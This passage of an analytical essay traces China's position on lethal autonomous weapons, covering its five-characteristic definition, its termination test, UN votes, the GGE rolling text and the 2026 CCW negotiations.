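China's own weapons would probably fall outside the definition too. Bode and colleagues mention the CH-901 and WS-43 loitering munitions, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. None of this suggests that they kill indiscriminately, learn in the field or cannot be recalled. The researchers observed the Chinese delegation at the GGE and saw no clear sense of urgency about a binding instrument. Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute this ambivalence to competing practices in China's economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy.

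China's argument about legitimate defence is stronger. A ban on all weapons that select their own targets might rule out the kind of anti-rocket defence that delegations considered in 2018. That is a good reason to ban something narrower than autonomy itself, but it does not explain why the ban needs all five conditions. States could instead prohibit lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop. This would still allow an anti-rocket defence if its crew can cancel an attack, and the ban would not depend on whether a weapon learns. It would also cover the radar-hunting munition with no receiver, and a state that relies on such munitions could fairly call this a loss to its defence.

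China also had a practical argument, warning in paragraph 5 of the 2022 paper that a broader discussion brings more disagreements and makes any outcome harder to reach. Every state in the body had a veto, so settling for a small ban made sense if it could pass. But in July 2022 Russia still refused to accept that any new rules were necessary, so even a ban as small as China's had no prospect of consensus.

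## 2023 to 2026: later Chinese statements and the draft international rules

In April 2018 China wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol on autonomous weapons. By 2024 it supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". Gerald Mako, who quotes the phrase in the Lieber Institute article, takes it to mean that states must first agree on definitions and scope. China gives up little by setting this condition, since it can veto any definition.

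### Chinese statements in 2025

In April 2025 China sent the UN a general paper on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). China wrote that humans must remain the final subject of responsibility and that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It also proposed "tiered and categorized management" of military AI according to risk, with each country writing its own rules to suit its national conditions. This resembles the 2022 division into unacceptable and acceptable systems, but the 2025 paper gives no criteria for telling them apart. It mentions neither the five characteristics nor termination or suspension.

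China discussed the treaty again in October, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). It supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and said that states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation. It also wanted to prevent "indiscriminate killing and injuring", which recalls the fourth of its five characteristics, but it applied this aim to military AI generally and did not make it part of a definition. It did not mention termination or suspension.

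Two more documents followed on 27 November. One was the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). In its passage on human responsibility, China wanted all relevant weapons systems to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This concern is somewhat different from the one behind the termination test, because a weapon may need to be stopped even when it is doing exactly what its commander authorized.

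The other document was a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, which China (2025) submitted about two weeks after the meeting ended. Much of it concerns landmine clearance. In the paper's only paragraph on military AI, China endorses the GGE as the place to discuss LAWS and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paragraph includes none of the five characteristics and does not mention termination or suspension. It also does not mention a binding instrument, although China had supported one in principle a month earlier.

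This does not show that China has dropped the termination test, because these are short or general documents, and a diplomat writing two pages on conventional arms has little reason to restate a technical definition. Both the April submission and the November working paper refer to China's 2021 position paper, which called for human suspension at any time, so suspension remains part of Chinese policy, at least by reference. Neither document mentions the 2022 paper, with its five characteristics, by name.

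### Votes in the General Assembly

While the GGE was meeting in Geneva, the General Assembly began passing annual resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first on 1 November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). According to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), 164 states voted in favour and five against. China, Israel and Iran were among the eight that abstained, while the United States voted in favour.

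The committee approved a second resolution in November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The full General Assembly then adopted it with 166 votes in favour, up from 152 the year before (Podar, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 2024).

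Mako reports that China abstained in the committee again in November 2025, while Russia and the United States voted against the resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China may have disliked the push towards negotiations before states had agreed on scope, though this is a guess. It is very unlikely to have objected to the venue, since it regards the CCW as the most appropriate forum.

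The full UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN library's catalogue entry for the resolution lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, but this is probably a clerical error. Russia had voted against the draft less than a month earlier, and the note on sponsors refers to a different meeting from the one that adopted the resolution.

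A similar number of states, 163, were in favour in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. None of these resolutions is binding or can force states to negotiate in Geneva.

### How the rolling text defines LAWS

The GGE's work from 2024 to 2026 centred on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it performs those tasks. A system still counts as a LAWS if a person sets the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment or cause injury.

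This is close to the Red Cross definition that Long Kun and Xu Nengwu favoured in 2020, and far from China's. But most of what China put into its definition appears elsewhere in the draft, as a ground for prohibition or as a precaution:

| China's characteristic | December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Part of the name, but weapons that people can use non-lethally still count |
| Autonomy | Required, but only while the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target |
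| Impossibility for termination | Not required; states "should" provide for timely deactivation, an automatic stop, or both |
| Indiscriminate effect | Not required; the draft forbids using inherently indiscriminate LAWS |
| Evolution | Not required; states "should" ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |

The texts' structure matters more than their differences in wording. China's ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics at once, while the rolling text has a separate rule for each problem. The armed ground robot from the previous section, which shoots at anything warm, falls outside China's ban because it never learns. The rolling text counts it as a LAWS and forbids its use because it is inherently indiscriminate, regardless of what its software does.

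The draft also forbids using LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. The fact that a weapon cannot be stopped could help to show this. If a drone searches a large area for hours and nobody can call it back, its commander will find it harder to argue that its effects were limited. But a short flight time or a small search area might limit the effects enough, so this prohibition does not ban every weapon that cannot be stopped.

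### The deactivation clause

One of five measures in the rolling text for ensuring "context-appropriate human judgement and control" directly addresses stopping a weapon. Under it, states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

The "and/or" means that a timer is enough, even if nobody can intervene before it runs out. China's papers did not settle whether a timer alone was enough. In this respect, the draft is less demanding than China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons, which people can suspend at any time. A radar-hunting munition with a one-hour self-destruct mechanism but no receiver would satisfy the measure in the rolling text but not China's description. However, the measure applies to every LAWS, whereas China left it unclear whether its description was a requirement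 for all weapons outside the ban.

The word "timely" improves on China's "no way to terminate", because a stop command that takes effect after the weapon has struck is a way to terminate the operation but is not timely. Like China's clause, however, the measure does not set a failure rate of the kind found in the CCW's landmine protocol. It also uses the word "should", so a state that ignored it would not clearly be breaking a rule. A later paragraph adds that states "must" take the measures into account in design, development and use, which obliges them to consider a stop function but not necessarily to fit one.

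All of this was provisional. The group worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

### China at the September 2026 session

The GGE met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. The chair circulated a revised rolling text in June, a draft final report in July and further suggestions in August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the second session's opening. The group then had about 30 hours of meeting time to agree.

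Much of the argument over the definition concerned an exception for systems used against a specific target or group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack had already determined. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway said on the morning of 1 September that it understood the exception to cover a particular enemy vehicle with a known licence plate or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield.

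The chair had suggested narrowing the exception so that people would have to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Brazil, which had originally proposed a reference to the circumstances of the attack, said that without such a condition, a weapon would fall outside the rules because someone had picked its target, even if the operators did not know what the circumstances would be when it struck. A stop function addresses the same problem.

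China opposed making the moment of engagement a condition. Its delegate said that weapons "activated passively" have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance exactly when the weapons will engage. The delegate argued that if the exception required operators to know this, the definition would cover "a large number of non-autonomous weapons". China suggested that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account depending on operational context", and preferred to delete the phrase if states could not agree on that wording.

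The argument has some merit. Japan, Greece and Norway also doubted that anyone could fix the moment in advance, and they supported references to the timing or circumstances instead. But China's example of weapons that something else sets off is odd. Mines are the obvious case, and whoever lays a mine seldom knows which vehicle or person will set it off. Most mines would therefore fail the first half of the test, the specific target, even without the second half.

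China's amendment would have kept more weapons outside the definition, as its five characteristics do, but the question in Geneva was now whether a person had chosen the target. In this intervention, China did not raise termination, suspension or evolution, and it did not change the core formula of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Under this approach, an attack drone that nobody can recall might fall outside the definition, provided an operator picked its target before launch.

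Delegations disagreed about lethality again, four years after Canada questioned China's emphasis on it. The chair had proposed adding "with lethal force" to the definition. Israel and Greece welcomed this, while Canada, Belgium, Denmark and Norway preferred "force" alone. Belgium warned that the addition might exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. China said it was taking the floor "again", this time on matters "apart from the lethality".

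### Whether control has to last after launch

The same morning's debate on human control is more relevant to termination, although the main proposals did not use that word. China usually says that weapons must be under human control. The United States preferred "control" and said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control". Turkey added that human control over the use of force was not an established rule of customary law. By then the chair had changed the draft's "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because some delegations found the older order ambiguous.

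The chair also proposed a sentence allowing control to be direct or indirect, as long as people had determined that the attack would comply with international humanitarian law. The United States wanted to drop that condition, arguing that control could include measures people take before using the weapon and that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades.

If that is right, a weapon can be "under control" even if nobody can stop it after launch. Its users exercised control earlier by setting the search area, the target type and the timer. As worded, China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons appears to rule this out, because it requires both human control and the ability to suspend the weapon at any time. On this one point, China's written position is stricter than the American one.

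Turkey's comments show why some states resist a requirement for control during the attack. The draft's nearest equivalent to China's condition about evolution is a safeguard against systems that modify their own parameters. Turkey wanted to limit this safeguard because weapons may have to defend themselves and finish their missions when communications are degraded. It suggested that a person could authorize the later use of a modified system instead of approving every modification beforehand.

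### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, the chair later told the committee preparing the review conference (United Nations, 2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP article, described the report as a text by nearly 130 countries defining LAWS and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed a Washington Post investigation of the last day of negotiations. According to the investigation, the delegations reached consensus after American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards, including requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that states consider ethics, and that people review the targets an AI system identifies before a strike.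 Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly double the size of most other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

Tan does not list deactivation among the deletions, but gives only examples. The deactivation measure was probably still in the draft on 1 September. Stop Killer Robots said then that the measures ran from (a) to (d), and regretted the loss of the one on a defined perimeter. In December that measure had been last on the list, just after deactivation.

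China did not block the report. Xinhua described American and Russian conduct in some detail but did not say what the Chinese delegation did that day.

### Mako's assessment

In March 2026, before any of this, Mako wrote that the cumulative threshold had remained "unchanged in Beijing's contributions through the 2025 GGE sessions", and that China had issued no new working papers and had not shifted its rhetoric in early 2026. Mako expected only small adjustments to the rolling text, with perhaps some concessions on the terminology of human judgment.

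The prediction held up fairly well, since states spent September arguing over such terminology and the result was weak. Mako's claim about the threshold is harder to test, because the September debate was mainly about which weapons count as LAWS, not which ones to ban. China could join a consensus on a broad definition and still insist that only weapons with all five characteristics be prohibited.

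Chinese agreement to a binding ban on weapons that lack some of the five characteristics in China's definition would refute Mako's argument. The December draft would prohibit some such weapons, but its prohibitions largely restate what international humanitarian law already forbids, and the group left the legal nature of the text open.

China's 2025 statements use the term "human control". Mako incorrectly describes China's position as "Meaningful Human Control", a phrase China dismissed as too vague in 2016.

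Mako's other criticism concerns accountability. The law requires commanders to answer for unlawful attacks, but it is much harder to establish who was responsible when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous and China requires only "appropriate" human involvement. China must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but reveals very little about how it does so. Mako adds that other major powers are not much more open.

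A stop function only partly solves this problem. If an operator could have halted an attack and did not, investigators at least have a decision to examine. But an operator who had two seconds to react may take the blame for a design that other people approved. The December draft would require states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. Each state would still investigate itself, so Mako's worry about national self-assessment remains.

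### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text was cut back. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".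 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3:30 a.m.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. They did not settle its legal form, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the regulations could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view.

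Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the weak result, as do the activists quoted by the Associated Press. Neither account mentions China. The outcome fits China's stated position, since it keeps the subject in the CCW and commits nobody to binding rules yet. But that does not show that China worked for it, and dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the two-part structure that China had proposed in 2022.

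In October 2025, China wanted consensus on a working characterisation and on the scope of regulation before negotiating. That condition is now partly met, because the September report supplies a characterisation. States have not settled the scope, including whether to prohibit any weapons that existing law does not already forbid. China can again propose its five characteristics as the test for such a ban.
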